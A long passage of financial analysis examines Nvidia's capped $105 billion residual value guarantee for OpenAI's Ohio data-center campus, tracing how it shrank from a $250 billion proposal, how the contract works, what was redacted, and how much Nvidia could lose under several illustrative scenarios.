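Lenders therefore want to be repaid while the chips are still worth something. Two of the loans that CoreWeave guarantees run for about four and a half years, even though CoreWeave spreads the cost of its equipment over six years in its accounts. One of those loans covers only 70% of the cost of the GPUs, so CoreWeave has to provide the other 30% itself. If it defaulted early, the chips could lose a good deal of their value before the lenders lost anything.

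The shorter schedule makes the yearly payments much larger. At SpaceX's rate of 8.28%, repaying $100 billion in equal installments costs about $10 billion a year over 20 years, or about $26 billion a year over four years and nine months. If SB Energy borrowed for the building and the chips together over 20 years, its lenders would still be collecting payments in 2045 for chips that OpenAI had probably removed by the mid-2030s. That is one reason to keep the chips out of the building's loan.

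NVIDIA thinks investors underestimate how long its chips stay valuable. It points out that the A100, introduced in 2020, is still in commercial use, and that newer software lets older chips do more work. It also cites the rental price of the H100, the A100's successor, which rose on one-year contracts from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026.

These prices are good evidence against the view that a GPU is worthless after three or four years, but they come from a period when computing was scarce. A lender would be most likely to end up with OpenAI's chips in a slump, when other AI companies might be cutting back too and many used GPUs could reach the market at once. Newer chips also earn considerably more. By NVIDIA's own figures, a B200 from the later Blackwell generation rents for between $5.30 and $7.05 an hour, compared with a median on-demand price of $2.70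 in June 2026. An old chip uses power that a newer one could use more profitably, which matters a lot at a site with a fixed supply of electricity.

### Nvidia's $500 billion financing platforms

On 10 August, a week before the Ohio deal, Nvidia announced partnerships with the bank Goldman Sachs and five investment firms (Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield and KKR). The aim is to raise more than $500 billion over time from outside investors to finance AI computing. This figure is unrelated to the similar one for the cost of the Ohio campus.

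Through the platforms, special-purpose companies would borrow as much as tens of billions of dollars at a time, with computing equipment as collateral, and lease the equipment to Nvidia's customers, according to a person who spoke to Brush and colleagues. Goldman Sachs hopes to lead the bond sales.

Nvidia wants outside investors to provide the money and decide which customers to finance. In some cases it may promise to cover part of a fall in the equipment's value, up to 25% of a deal. If it gave the maximum support to the full $500 billion, it could lose up to $125 billion. It says it will judge each project separately, so its actual exposure should be smaller.

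Cheaper financing could help Nvidia sell more chips without lowering their price. Felix Wang of Hedgeye Risk Management, a research firm, told Brush and colleagues that the arrangement had in effect made Nvidia's product cheaper but would also make future demand depend more on credit conditions. If lenders became nervous and raised their rates, some customers could no longer afford the chips.

The $500 billion is a target. The companies had signed memorandums of understanding, which set out their intentions, and the partnerships depended on final agreements, according to the joint press release (Apollo, 2026). Two days later, Fortune (2026) noted that the size of each arrangement was unknown. Some of the money may not be new, since executives told Bloomberg that many deals already in progress would count toward the total.

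None of these sources links the platforms to Ohio. The press release does not name OpenAI or PORTS-Pike. NVIDIA's quarterly results, published on 26 August, list the platforms and the Ohio site as separate items. Burke, writing three days after the Ohio announcement, left open whether debt from the platforms would help pay for the campus.

The connection would make sense, since Nvidia intends the platforms for leading AI labs, among others, and OpenAI will need a great deal of equipment. But financing $350 billion of chips for Ohio would use 70% of the $500 billion target. Nvidia says the target is not a commitment to a single customer, and investors would probably not want so much of their money to depend on one tenant. One generation of equipment for the first 4.25 IT-GW would use 30% to 40% of the target, which is still a lot but more plausible.

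SpaceX's lease may be the platforms' first deal. Four of the six partners belong to the group behind the lease, but Cape Fear Advisors could not tell from the filings whether it is a platform deal. If it is, the platforms' first customer has much stronger credit than OpenAI.

### What became of the $350 billion talks

It is unclear whether the talks on chip financing ended, stalled or continued in private. Brush and colleagues mentioned them on 11 August, but only as background from July. When Nvidia described its support for the Ohio site on 17 August, it listed lease payments, power payments and residual value, but no loan for chips.

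Nvidia may have decided that outside investors should take on this part of the project. That fits its announcement of the platforms two weeks after the July reports, when it said they would bring independent money into the market. But Nvidia has not said that the platforms replaced the talks with OpenAI, and it could have been working on both for months.

Nvidia has since become more cautious about financing its customers. In November, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told analysts that the company was looking hard at which businesses it wanted to help. *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Kress was by then also interim chief executive, after Huang's removal. A loan of $350 billion to one unrated company would be hard to reconcile with that approach.

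Kress also said that the Ohio guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way. So OpenAI will have to make some progress on buying chips before SB Energy can rely on the guarantee, even though it does not cover the chips.

OpenAI does not need all the money at once. At Nvidia's prices, the equipment for the first 800 megawatts would cost about $28 billion to $38 billion. That is less than the $51.3 billion limit on SpaceX's lease, so a deal of the necessary size is possible, at least for a customer with good credit.

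## Why did the guarantee shrink from $250 billion to $105 billion?

The guarantee shrank mostly because it covered less of the campus. In July, Nvidia was discussing a guarantee for the whole 8 IT-GW site, but the one it signed in August covered 4.25 IT-GW. It also promised about a fifth less per gigawatt. People familiar with the talks told The Wall Street Journal that Nvidia was responding to worried investors, but Nvidia gave no reason in its announcements.

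### How investors reacted in July

Nvidia's shares closed about 5% lower, at $196.51, on Monday, 27 July, when investors first traded on the Journal's story. The company lost roughly $250 billion of market value, and Apple overtook it as the world's most valuable company, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia announced $750bn of AI deals. Its own credit market flinched*.

The loss is a poor measure of what investors thought the guarantee would cost, even though it matches the size of the proposed guarantee. It would be accurate only if they expected Nvidia to pay out the full amount and sell no extra chips in return. Some were probably worried about what the proposal implied for AI companies in general. Billy Leung, a strategist at the fund manager Global X, called the proposal "as much a reminder of funding strain" as a sign of demand.

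Insuring Nvidia's debt also became more expensive. Investors can insure a company's debt by paying a yearly premium for a credit default swap. Traders quote the premium in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, of the debt insured. The premium on Nvidia's five-year swaps rose by about 14 basis points during that Monday to a record of about 82, according to 龙 in *英伟达CDS创纪录飙升，甲骨文遭降级*. At that price, insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt cost about $82,000 a year. The increase was the largest within a day since active trading in the swaps began in November 2025.

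The Ohio report caused only part of the increase in Nvidia's premium. The premium had been about 40 basis points at the start of July, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia calms its own credit market*, so roughly two-thirds of the month's increase came before that Monday. Nvidia had also announced other large deals since the previous Friday, including one with South Korea's SK Group that it valued at more than $500 billion.

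Investors were already nervous about lending to companies that build data centers. Oracle's premium had reached a record 212 basis points as traders considered whether cheap Chinese AI models would make computing less profitable, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). Alphabet's premium also hit a record that Monday, after the company reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since going public. Traders considered Nvidia's debt less safe than a month earlier, but still much safer than Oracle's, with a premium well under half as high.

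Analysts disagreed about how much the proposal mattered. The investment research firm Morningstar, in its note *Nvidia*, kept its fair value estimate at $280 a share, more than 40% above Monday's close. It argued that demand for AI computing was real and that guarantees would help Nvidia sell more equipment. Hoffman (2026), in *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*, compared Nvidia to a parent co-signing a lease, which usually turns out fine. But Hoffman also pointed to AIG, the insurer that backed risky mortgage debt before the 2008 financial crisis, and left open whether Nvidia could carry the risk any better.

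Nvidia's swap premium fell in the second week of August, after Huang stressed that outside investors would fund the $500 billion financing platforms. The drop came before any report of a smaller Ohio guarantee, so reducing the guarantee cannot have caused it.

### From "less than $120 billion" to $105 billion

On Friday, 14 August, the Journal reported that Nvidia now expected to guarantee less than $120 billion at first, covering only the first phase of the campus. According to Reuters' *Nvidia scales back funding guarantee for Ohio OpenAI data center, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI was still discussing a binding lease for the campus's full 10 gigawatts.

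The first phase was to be about 5 gigawatts, half the total, and the parties would arrange financing for the rest later (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). According to Wallstreetcn's account of the Journal story, the guarantee still covered the lease and the construction debt.

The next day, The Information reported that Nvidia was considering investing up to $3 billion in SB Energy, half at signing and half when SB Energy went public, as The Next Web noted. The $1.5 billion that Nvidia announced two days later matches the first half.

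Nvidia disclosed the $105 billion figure on 17 August in a Form 8-K, the filing in which US companies tell investors about major events. In it, Nvidia describes its total obligation as "cumulatively capped at $105 billion for its initial commitment" (quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas*, 2026).

Fortune treated the $120 billion and $105 billion figures as two separate reductions. They may well describe the same deal, because the Journal's sources could have given $120 billion as a rounded upper limit when the terms were almost final.

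| | July proposal | Report of 14 August | Signed deal, 17 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity covered | Whole campus: 10 GW of generation, or 8 IT-GW | First phase: about 5 GW, or 4 IT-GW | 4.25 IT-GW |
| Amount | About $250 billion | Less than $120 billion | Up to $105 billion |
| What Nvidia guarantees | OpenAI's lease and SB Energy's construction debt | The lease and construction debt for the first phase | A minimum value for the leased property if OpenAI defaults |
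| Rest of the campus | Already included | Nvidia to decide later | Nvidia may add the other 3.75 IT-GW |

eWeek noted that the companies had not disclosed the July terms, so the proposed wording may have been closer to the final contract than it appears from the table.

### Less capacity, and less for each gigawatt

The July proposal works out to about $31.3 billion per IT-GW ($250 billion divided by 8). The signed cap is about $24.7 billion per IT-GW ($105 billion divided by 4.25), or 21% less.

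At the July rate of $31.3 billion per IT-GW, a guarantee covering 4.25 IT-GW would have been about $133 billion. By this calculation, the smaller capacity accounts for $117 billion of the reduction and the lower rate for the other $28 billion. The split is different if the lower rate is applied first. At the August rate, a guarantee covering all 8 IT-GW would have been up to $198 billion, so the lower rate would account for $52 billion of the reduction and the smaller capacity for $93 billion.

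Both calculations are valid, so the smaller capacity accounts for 64% to 81% of the $145 billion reduction, and the lower rate accounts for the rest.

Per gigawatt of generating capacity, the guarantee also fell 21%, from $25 billion to about $20 billion. This drop is easy to miss because dividing $250 billion by the 10 gigawatts in the July headlines, and $105 billion by the 4.25 gigawatts in the signed deal, gives about $25 billion per gigawatt both times. Nvidia then seems to have covered a smaller site on the same terms, but the 10 gigawatts are generating capacity and the 4.25 are IT capacity.

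The July figure was approximate, but rounding probably doesn't explain the difference. If the rate had stayed the same, the true July figure would have been about $198 billion, which would normally be rounded to $200 billion rather than $250 billion.

The rate may have fallen partly because the guarantee now depends on the property's value. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, Huang put the cost of land, power and shell at roughly $15 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt. The July rate was about twice that cost, which would fit a guarantee of 20 years of rent. The August rate is about one and a half times the cost. Some of the remaining gap may be power and transmission-related costs, which Nvidia's quarterly report includes in the guarantee, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*.

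The first half of the campus may also be cheaper to support than the second, because its first 800 megawatts should need little new power infrastructure. If so, the average for the whole site would overstate what the first half needed, and some of the apparent cut in the rate would only reflect which buildings Nvidia chose to cover.

### What the rest of the campus could add

Extending Nvidia's guarantee to the other 3.75 IT-GW at the August rate would add about $93 billion, for a total of about $198 billion. These figures are extrapolations, not contract terms. The $105 billion cap applies only to the initial commitment, and Nvidia announced no amount for an extension.

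Extending the guarantee could therefore restore about $93 billion of the $145 billion cut. The other $52 billion would remain cut, provided the rate stayed the same. Investors who objected to the size of the July proposal could still face a guarantee almost four-fifths as large.

The rate for the second half could be quite different. New power lines might raise it, while a financially stronger OpenAI might need less support or none. The existing guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. The guarantees for the two halves might also never be at their full amounts at the same time. NVIDIA expects the first guarantees to take effect between 2028 and 2030, and it expects its exposure to decline as OpenAI pays its rent.

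According to the filing, Nvidia alone decides whether to extend the guarantee. It has a commercial reason to do so, because it expects an extension to increase the computing equipment it could supply to OpenAI from about 12 gigawatts to about 16.

### Why Nvidia cut it

The Journal's report of 14 August is the only direct evidence of Nvidia's motive. Its sources said Nvidia changed the plan after investors raised concerns about the company's exposure to risk. Reuters, The Next Web and Wallstreetcn were repeating the Journal's reporting, so they add little evidence. Nvidia did not respond to Reuters or Fortune. The Journal's sources may also have wanted shareholders to think Nvidia had listened to them.

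The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* argued that the share price drove the cut, because nothing about the campus had changed in the three weeks between the two reports. The timing makes this explanation more plausible, but the talks were at an early stage in July and the terms could have changed anyway.

Nvidia had also pulled back from OpenAI before. In September 2025, the two companies announced that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as part of a plan for at least 10 gigawatts of computing. That deal stalled after some people inside Nvidia expressed doubts, according to The Next Web. Similar doubts could have led Nvidia to reduce the Ohio guarantee without any pressure from shareholders, though no source has reported this.

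Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Patrizio that Nvidia had been "sticking their neck out a bit too far" and had made investors very nervous. Howard saw the financing platforms as a way to spread the risk. This is an outsider's judgment. The platforms are also mainly for computing equipment, so they don't directly replace a guarantee on buildings.

Another explanation is that Nvidia did not need to guarantee the whole campus yet. The companies themselves have said that they will build it in phases, so the evidence for the schedule is much better than the evidence for any motive. The first 4.25 IT-GW should enter service by 2030, while construction of the full campus continues through 2032. By waiting, Nvidia can see whether OpenAI pays its early rent before promising more. But none of the companies has said that the schedule caused the cut, and they presumably knew in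 July that they would build the campus in phases.

The Next Web put more weight on the change in the type of guarantee, arguing that Nvidia now backs the buildings instead of the rent. The 8-K makes clear that the signed contract depends on the property's value, but this may not have been new in August, since little had been disclosed about the July terms. The Next Web also draws too sharp a distinction between buildings and rent, because Nvidia says its support includes defined portions of the lease and power payments. A change in the type of guarantee could explain the lower amount per gigawatt, but not why Nvidia left out nearly half the campus.

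Patrizio suggested that Nvidia might have lost confidence in OpenAI or might expect AI spending to slow, but offered no evidence for either. Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in the landlord, which it would have been unlikely to do if it expected a slowdown.

Investor pressure is probably the main reason Nvidia acted when it did, although the evidence for this comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources. The phased schedule is compatible with this explanation, because Nvidia could reassure its shareholders without losing the site by guaranteeing the first half and keeping an option on the rest.

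## How does the signed guarantee work?

If OpenAI stops paying for one of the Ohio buildings, Nvidia can take over the lease, have SB Energy look for a new tenant or a buyer, let the lease end, or put off the decision for up to a year. If SB Energy then recovers less than an amount fixed in advance, Nvidia owes it the difference. Nvidia may also have to pay some lease and power costs while the building has no paying tenant. The guarantee is capped at $105 billion for the first 4.25 IT-GW as a whole.

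Nvidia first described these terms in the Form 8-K it filed on 17 August. Nine days later, it attached the contract, titled "Form of Residual Value Guaranty", to its quarterly report. The document is a template, with blanks for the date and the landlord's name, because Nvidia signed several guaranties for different parts of the campus. Nvidia removed many terms from the public copy, so readers have to infer some of the contract from the surrounding text.

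### Who has promised what

Each guaranty is a contract between Nvidia and a landlord company affiliated with SB Energy. The tenant is an affiliate of OpenAI, and the tenant's parent company has guaranteed everything it owes. Nvidia redacted the parent's name, but it is presumably OpenAI Group PBC, which the quarterly report names in its notes on the deal. Without the parent's guarantee, SB Energy might have a claim only on a subsidiary with few assets.

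The landlord's side also has obligations for electricity. The contract's "Power Affiliate", a company the landlord apparently controls, will buy power for the site and make a commitment to the grid company so that certain transmission upgrades get finished. SB Energy will need OpenAI's payments to cover these costs as well as the buildings.

According to the contract's opening statements, the landlord agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia delivered the guaranty. Lawyers often include such statements to show that each side gave something in return, so the wording does not prove that SB Energy would have refused the lease without the guaranty. It is still the most direct evidence that the lease depended on Nvidia's credit.

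### When each guaranty takes effect

A guaranty generally takes effect when the lease it covers begins. Nvidia expects the guaranteed amounts to increase as SB Energy completes nine construction phases, the first in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which runs from late January 2028 to late January 2029.

If the nine phases were the same size, each would have about 470 megawatts of IT power and a cap of about $11.7 billion. The phases probably differ in size, though, and Nvidia has not published the amounts. Each phase has its own 20-year lease, so the guaranty on a building that opened in 2028 could last until 2048, or until 2050 if the building opened in 2030.

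The building must also meet the contract's "RFS conditions" (probably "ready for service") before Nvidia owes anything for a loss in value. SB Energy has to meet these conditions as if the lease were still in force and Nvidia were the tenant. If OpenAI failed when a building was half finished, SB Energy would have to complete it before it could collect. If SB Energy decided that finishing no longer made commercial sense, it and Nvidia could agree to abandon the work, and the guaranty would end.

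Under the published clauses, lenders cannot count on Nvidia to repay a loan on an unfinished building. There may be exceptions, because Nvidia removed a qualification to the start date and the amount of a "Pre-RFS Termination Payment" from the public text. The name suggests this payment would be due if the arrangement ended before the building was ready, but the public text does not show who would pay it.

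### From a missed payment to a claim

If OpenAI misses a rent payment, SB Energy must notify Nvidia and does not immediately have a claim on it. Nvidia may then fix the default on OpenAI's behalf within the time the lease allows, but it has no duty to do so. If OpenAI were only short of cash for a few weeks, covering one payment could cost Nvidia much less than letting the lease collapse.

If nobody pays in time, OpenAI is in what the contract calls a monetary default. SB Energy can call on the guaranty after a monetary default or an insolvency default under the lease, if it has the right to terminate the lease and intends to do so. It does not need to have sent a termination notice.

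The August 8-K gave a simpler version, according to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026). It listed two triggers, an insolvency that leads to a default and a failure to make payments, but omitted the condition that the landlord must also intend to terminate the lease. Because of that condition, SB Energy cannot keep a struggling OpenAI in the building for years and bill Nvidia for the missing rent.

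Once the conditions are met, SB Energy sends Nvidia a notice that starts a verification period. During this period, Nvidia checks the claim, chooses what to do next, and must pay certain costs that fall due. The public copy doesn't say how long the period lasts or what the costs are. SB Energy cannot terminate the lease until Nvidia has had this time to choose.

Because each guaranty relates to a particular lease, OpenAI could default on one building and keep paying for the others. OpenAI's insolvency would probably affect all the leases at once. Unless the redacted terms prevent it, Nvidia might then treat the buildings differently, for instance by taking over the lease on the newest and selling an older one.

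### Nvidia's five choices

Nvidia can take over the lease or name another company as the new tenant. Nvidia would then not owe the covered loss amount (the lump sum that makes up the landlord's shortfall), but whoever took over the lease would have to pay for the building. This could suit Nvidia if it wanted the computing capacity or had a cloud company ready to move in.

Nvidia can instead require SB Energy to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to relet the building. SB Energy would have to try seriously, but it would not be in breach just because it failed to find a tenant. The landlord may sometimes be able to choose reletting too, since one clause refers to a choice by "Guarantor or Landlord".

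If Nvidia prefers a sale, SB Energy has to put the property on the market. The contract defines the proceeds as the cash SB Energy receives, minus its transaction costs up to a set percentage. That limit protects Nvidia from a larger shortfall if fees are high.

Nvidia can also let SB Energy end the lease, which the contract calls the rejection option. Nvidia removed all the terms of this option, so it is unclear how the parties would value a building that nobody had yet bought or leased.

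Nvidia's last option is to defer its decision for up to a year after the verification period. During that time, it would pay specified costs and could choose one of the other four options at any point. A year might be long enough for another tenant to appear, or for OpenAI to raise more money.

The published clauses present reletting and a sale as alternatives and leave the choice mainly to Nvidia. The Next Web reported that SB Energy must try reletting first, though its article later mentions this choice too. The redacted terms could still require trying one before the other.

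SB Energy's lenders cannot easily take these choices away. If a lender has a claim on the property, its agreement with SB Energy must preserve Nvidia's rights under the guaranty. Otherwise the lender could seize the building after a default and sell it quickly for enough to repay its own loan, leaving Nvidia to pay more.

The contract also protects any equipment Nvidia owns inside the buildings. Nvidia may enter to inspect, remove or sell it, and the landlord gives up any claim to it. The parties evidently allowed for Nvidia keeping ownership of some machines, perhaps by leasing them to OpenAI, but the clause does not show that Nvidia plans to do so.

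### How much Nvidia would owe

Each guaranty has a schedule of guaranteed minimum values. The 8-K, as quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026), describes Nvidia's payment as "generally equal to any shortfall" between the guaranteed minimum and what SB Energy recovers through a replacement lease or sale. If SB Energy recovers more than the minimum, the covered loss amount is zero.

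The actual formula may be more complicated. The public copy defines several terms that it never uses, including a discount rate and the landlord's rate of return on its own money, so the redacted passages presumably use them. A discount rate could convert a new tenant's future rent into a single value today. The landlord's return might be used to stop SB Energy from profiting from a default or to promise it some minimum return, but the public text does not show which.

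The guaranteed minimum value is agreed in advance, so a fall in property prices does not lower it. It consists of data-center, power and transmission-related costs. NVIDIA expects the guaranteed amount to decrease over each 20-year lease. By the later years, SB Energy should have collected much of its rent and paid off much of its debt, so it would need less protection.

Each guaranty also has its own liability limit, and the $105 billion cap covers all of them together, so SB Energy could not use the whole $105 billion to cover a very large loss on one phase. Nvidia could owe somewhat more than the individual limit because some lease and power costs do not count toward it, and the contract refers to another exception within the redacted loss formula. Nvidia has told investors that $105 billion is its maximum gross exposure, so these extra amounts presumably have to fit within the total,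 but the contract's wording is less clear on this.

SB Energy and OpenAI cannot increase Nvidia's liability by changing the lease on their own. If they agreed to a higher rent without Nvidia's written consent, for example, Nvidia would not have to pay the increase, even if it later took over the lease.

### An example with one phase

The numbers in this example are invented, and the calculation follows the 8-K's summary because Nvidia has not published the formula. Suppose OpenAI rents one phase for $1.2 billion a year and stops paying after six years, with 14 years left on the lease and a guaranteed minimum value of $8 billion. At a discount rate of 8%, the remaining rent would have been worth about $9.9 billion to SB Energy, so Nvidia has guaranteed only part of it.

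Suppose Nvidia chooses a sale, a buyer pays $6.2 billion, and transaction costs are $200 million. SB Energy would keep $6 billion, $2 billion less than the guaranteed minimum.

Suppose Nvidia chooses reletting and a new tenant signs for the remaining 14 years at $800 million a year, a third less than OpenAI was paying. Discounted at 8%, that rent is worth about $6.6 billion today, which leaves a shortfall of $1.4 billion.

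Finding a buyer or tenant also takes time. Suppose $900 million of lease and power costs fall due after the claim begins, and SB Energy has $600 million available from OpenAI's security deposit and a reserve account for loan payments. The contract generally requires SB Energy to use that money before it asks Nvidia to cover such costs, so Nvidia pays the remaining $300 million.

| Invented figures | Sale | Reletting at a lower rent |
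|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum value | $8.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Amount SB Energy recovers | $6.0 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Covered loss amount | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Lease and power costs left for Nvidia | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Nvidia's total payment | $2.3 billion | $1.7 billion |

Excluding the costs during the search, SB Energy ends up with $8 billion in value either way. That is nearly $2 billion less than OpenAI's remaining rent was worth, and SB Energy bears that loss.

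This also helps explain why Nvidia would want to control what happens after a default. SB Energy would end up with $8 billion whether it recovered $5 billion or $7 billion from a sale, so it would have little reason to hold out for a better price. Nvidia would pay $2 billion less at the higher price.

Taking over the lease could cost Nvidia more than reletting. If Nvidia had to pay the full $1.2 billion a year and could sublet the building for only $800 million, it would lose $400 million a year, with a present value of about $3.3 billion. Nvidia would probably take over the lease only if it expected rents to recover or had a use for the building itself. The redacted terms might also give it a lower rent.

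When a new tenant pays less, the amount Nvidia owes depends heavily on the discount rate. At 6%, the new rent in the example would be worth $7.4 billion, and Nvidia's covered loss amount would be about $600 million. At 10%, the same rent would be worth $5.9 billion, and Nvidia would owe about $2.1 billion.

### OpenAI's parent and the promise to repay

To collect from Nvidia, SB Energy must also pursue OpenAI. As long as Nvidia keeps up certain payments it already owes, SB Energy can enforce Nvidia's guaranty only while it also claims on the tenant's insurance for lost rent and business interruption and pursues the parent company under the parent's own guarantee. It can do all this at the same time, so Nvidia cannot delay payment until a long bankruptcy case ends.

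Any money SB Energy collects from the insurer or OpenAI's parent reduces Nvidia's liability limit by the same amount. If the money arrives after Nvidia has paid the covered loss amount, SB Energy must pass it on to Nvidia. In the sale example, a later payment of $500 million from the parent would reduce Nvidia's cost from $2.3 billion to $1.8 billion.

OpenAI has also agreed to "reimburse and indemnify NVIDIA for any and all amounts actually paid," according to the 8-K, as quoted by State of AI. This promise is probably in a separate letter agreement between Nvidia and a party whose name Nvidia removed. The published guaranty mentions that agreement but does not include the promise.

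State of AI argued that the promise comes due only when OpenAI cannot keep it. That is close to the truth if OpenAI is insolvent, but OpenAI could also stop paying for a building while it still had money, for example because it no longer needed the space or was in a dispute with SB Energy. The promise would then prevent OpenAI from leaving Nvidia with the cost.

In a bankruptcy, OpenAI's creditors might recover part of what they were owed. But Nvidia would have to wait, because the guaranty puts its claims against the tenant behind SB Energy's. If Nvidia received money from those claims before SB Energy had its full covered loss amount, Nvidia would have to hand it over. The promise is probably most useful for discouraging OpenAI from abandoning buildings it can afford to keep.

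### How a guaranty ends

The 8-K listed four events that would end Nvidia's obligations, one of them a general category for "other customary termination events". The contract lists nine, although Nvidia removed three of them from the public copy. The remaining six are:

- Twenty years pass after the lease commences.
- OpenAI terminates the lease in a way that the lease allows.
- Nvidia, the tenant or the tenant's parent pays the covered loss amount in full.
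- OpenAI gives SB Energy a bank guaranty, letter of credit or surety bond from an issuer with a sufficient credit rating.
- The tenant or its parent achieves the required credit rating.
- A replacement tenant, or a company that guarantees its obligations, achieves the required rating.

Nvidia's guarantee lasts only until OpenAI has a high enough credit rating of its own. Nvidia did not publish the required rating. Investment grade seems a reasonable guess, but the parties could have chosen something higher.

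Long-term lenders risk losing the guaranty before their loans are repaid. A bank might make a 20-year loan in 2029 partly because of Nvidia's guaranty. If OpenAI achieved the required rating in 2032, the guaranty would end, and nothing in the published clauses would reinstate it if a rating agency downgraded OpenAI in 2035. The redacted text may address this, perhaps by requiring OpenAI to hold the rating for some time before the guaranty ends.

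If OpenAI used a right to terminate the lease, SB Energy would lose both its tenant and Nvidia's guaranty. The companies have not published the lease, so outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI could leave or how much it would have to pay.

### Does Nvidia back the rent or the buildings?

The Next Web says Nvidia backs the buildings and not the rent, but Nvidia says it also supports parts of the lease and power payments.

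The contract supports Nvidia's description. While a building has no paying tenant, Nvidia may have to pay lease and power costs as they fall due. After SB Energy sells or relets the building, Nvidia may also owe a lump sum. The Next Web was right that Nvidia does not have to cover every missed rent payment and that SB Energy's recoveries reduce the lump sum. But it mentions project costs only for the case where Nvidia defers a decision, which makes Nvidia's support for the lease seem narrower than it is.

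Even the lump sum depends partly on rent, since the 8-K refers to the guaranteed minimum value "of a lease", not of a building. If a new tenant pays less than OpenAI did, Nvidia's payment can replace some of SB Energy's lost rent.

Despite its title, the contract mainly protects SB Energy if OpenAI defaults, and the property's value helps determine how much of the loss Nvidia has to cover. If OpenAI pays its rent for 20 years and the buildings are then worthless, Nvidia owes nothing. The Next Web also compared the arrangement to a car lease, but under a typical residual value guarantee on a car, the guarantor pays if the car is worth less than expected at the end of the lease, even if the driver has made every payment.

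### What Nvidia removed from the public copy

US securities rules allow companies to remove terms from a published contract if the terms are not material to investors and the company treats them as confidential. Companies can also omit some schedules. The main gaps in Nvidia's contract are:

- the formula for the covered loss amount, and the discount rate
- the schedule of guaranteed minimum values and individual liability limits
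- the definition of the lease and power costs that Nvidia might have to pay
- the length of the verification period, and what Nvidia must pay during it or during a deferral
- the detailed terms for taking over the lease, reletting, selling or letting the lease end
- the credit ratings required of OpenAI, a replacement tenant, or a bank that provides security
- three of the events that end the guaranty
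- the exception to the start date, and the payment for ending the arrangement before a building is ready
- the legal defenses that Nvidia has agreed not to use against a claim

The loss formula seems material to a guarantee worth up to $105 billion. State of AI considered the missing schedule more important than the cap, because the cap gives only the worst case. In the sale example, lowering the guaranteed minimum from $8 billion to $7 billion would halve the covered loss without changing the $105 billion cap.

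The confidentiality clause allows SB Energy to show the guaranty to lenders, bondholders and rating agencies that need the information. All except the rating agencies must agree to keep it private. Lenders can therefore use the actual formula to set their interest rates, while Nvidia's shareholders have to estimate the company's exposure from the cap and a summary.

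## How much could Nvidia lose?

Nvidia's loss on the Ohio guarantee could approach $105 billion, but only if OpenAI failed soon after the last of the covered buildings opened, around 2030, and SB Energy recovered almost nothing from them. On milder assumptions, Nvidia might lose about $10 billion if other companies wanted the buildings, or about $60 billion in a severe AI slump. At its current profits, Nvidia could pay any of these sums within a year, but in a slump its chip sales and investments would be falling too.

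### Why the cap is not the expected loss

Nvidia's exposure, the most it could owe at a given time, is still zero because none of the Ohio leases has begun. Nvidia (2026) expects its exposure to rise as the phases open and then fall over each 20-year lease.

The actual schedule is secret, so the table uses a simple assumed one in which nine equal phases open three months apart, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Nvidia's limit on each phase starts at about $11.7 billion and falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero.

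| Date | Phases open | Most Nvidia could owe |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 0 | $0 |
| Mid-2028 | 1 | $12 billion |
| Mid-2029 | 5 | $57 billion |
| Mid-2030 | 9 | $100 billion |
| Mid-2035 | 9 | $74 billion |
| Mid-2040 | 9 | $47 billion |
| Mid-2045 | 9 | $21 billion |

In this example, the total never quite reaches $105 billion because the limits on the earliest phases have already started to fall when the last phase opens. The real limits may fall more slowly at first. If they follow the balance of a 20-year loan at 6% interest, repaid in equal installments, 64% would remain after ten years, compared with 50% in the example. Construction delays would push the peak past 2030.

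Even at the peak, Nvidia would owe the full amount only if SB Energy recovered almost nothing by reletting or selling the buildings.

### Three ways OpenAI could fail

The next table applies the example to three possible failures. For 2032, it rounds Nvidia's exposure to $90 billion. It also assumes that Nvidia has guaranteed a minimum value equal to its limit, and that lease and power costs for all nine phases come to $8 billion a year while SB Energy looks for a tenant or buyer. About $6 billion of that would repay the cost of the site and buildings over 20 years at 6%, based on Huang's estimate of $15 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt. The other $2 billion is an allowance for power.

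| | Strong market | AI slump | Early failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI fails | Mid-2032 | Mid-2032 | Late 2028 |
| Phases open | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Guaranteed minimum value | $90 billion | $90 billion | $23 billion |
| Share of that value SB Energy recovers | 95% | 40% | 60% |
| Shortfall | $4.5 billion | $54 billion | $9.2 billion |
| Time needed to find a tenant or buyer | 6 months | 1 year | 1 year |
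| Lease and power costs in that time | $4 billion | $8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Nvidia pays | $8.5 billion | $62 billion | $11 billion |

In the strong-market case, OpenAI fails because it lost customers to its rivals, while demand for AI computing still exceeds supply. This is plausible, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue is already well above OpenAI's. Anthropic or another company that had wanted the site's power might take over the buildings quickly. Nvidia would then pay little beyond the costs of finding a new tenant.

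The site must use Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions. Google designs its own AI chips and might want to install them. If the restriction still applied after OpenAI left, Nvidia might have to either drop it or accept a weaker tenant, which would increase Nvidia's payment.

In the AI-slump case, OpenAI fails because demand for computing has collapsed or investors have stopped funding AI companies. Other data centers are half empty, so SB Energy has to accept a low price. Nobody has had to sell a campus of this size in a slump, so the 40% recovery is a guess. Each additional ten percentage points of recovery would reduce Nvidia's payment by $9 billion. If SB Energy recovered nothing, Nvidia would owe at least $90 billion.

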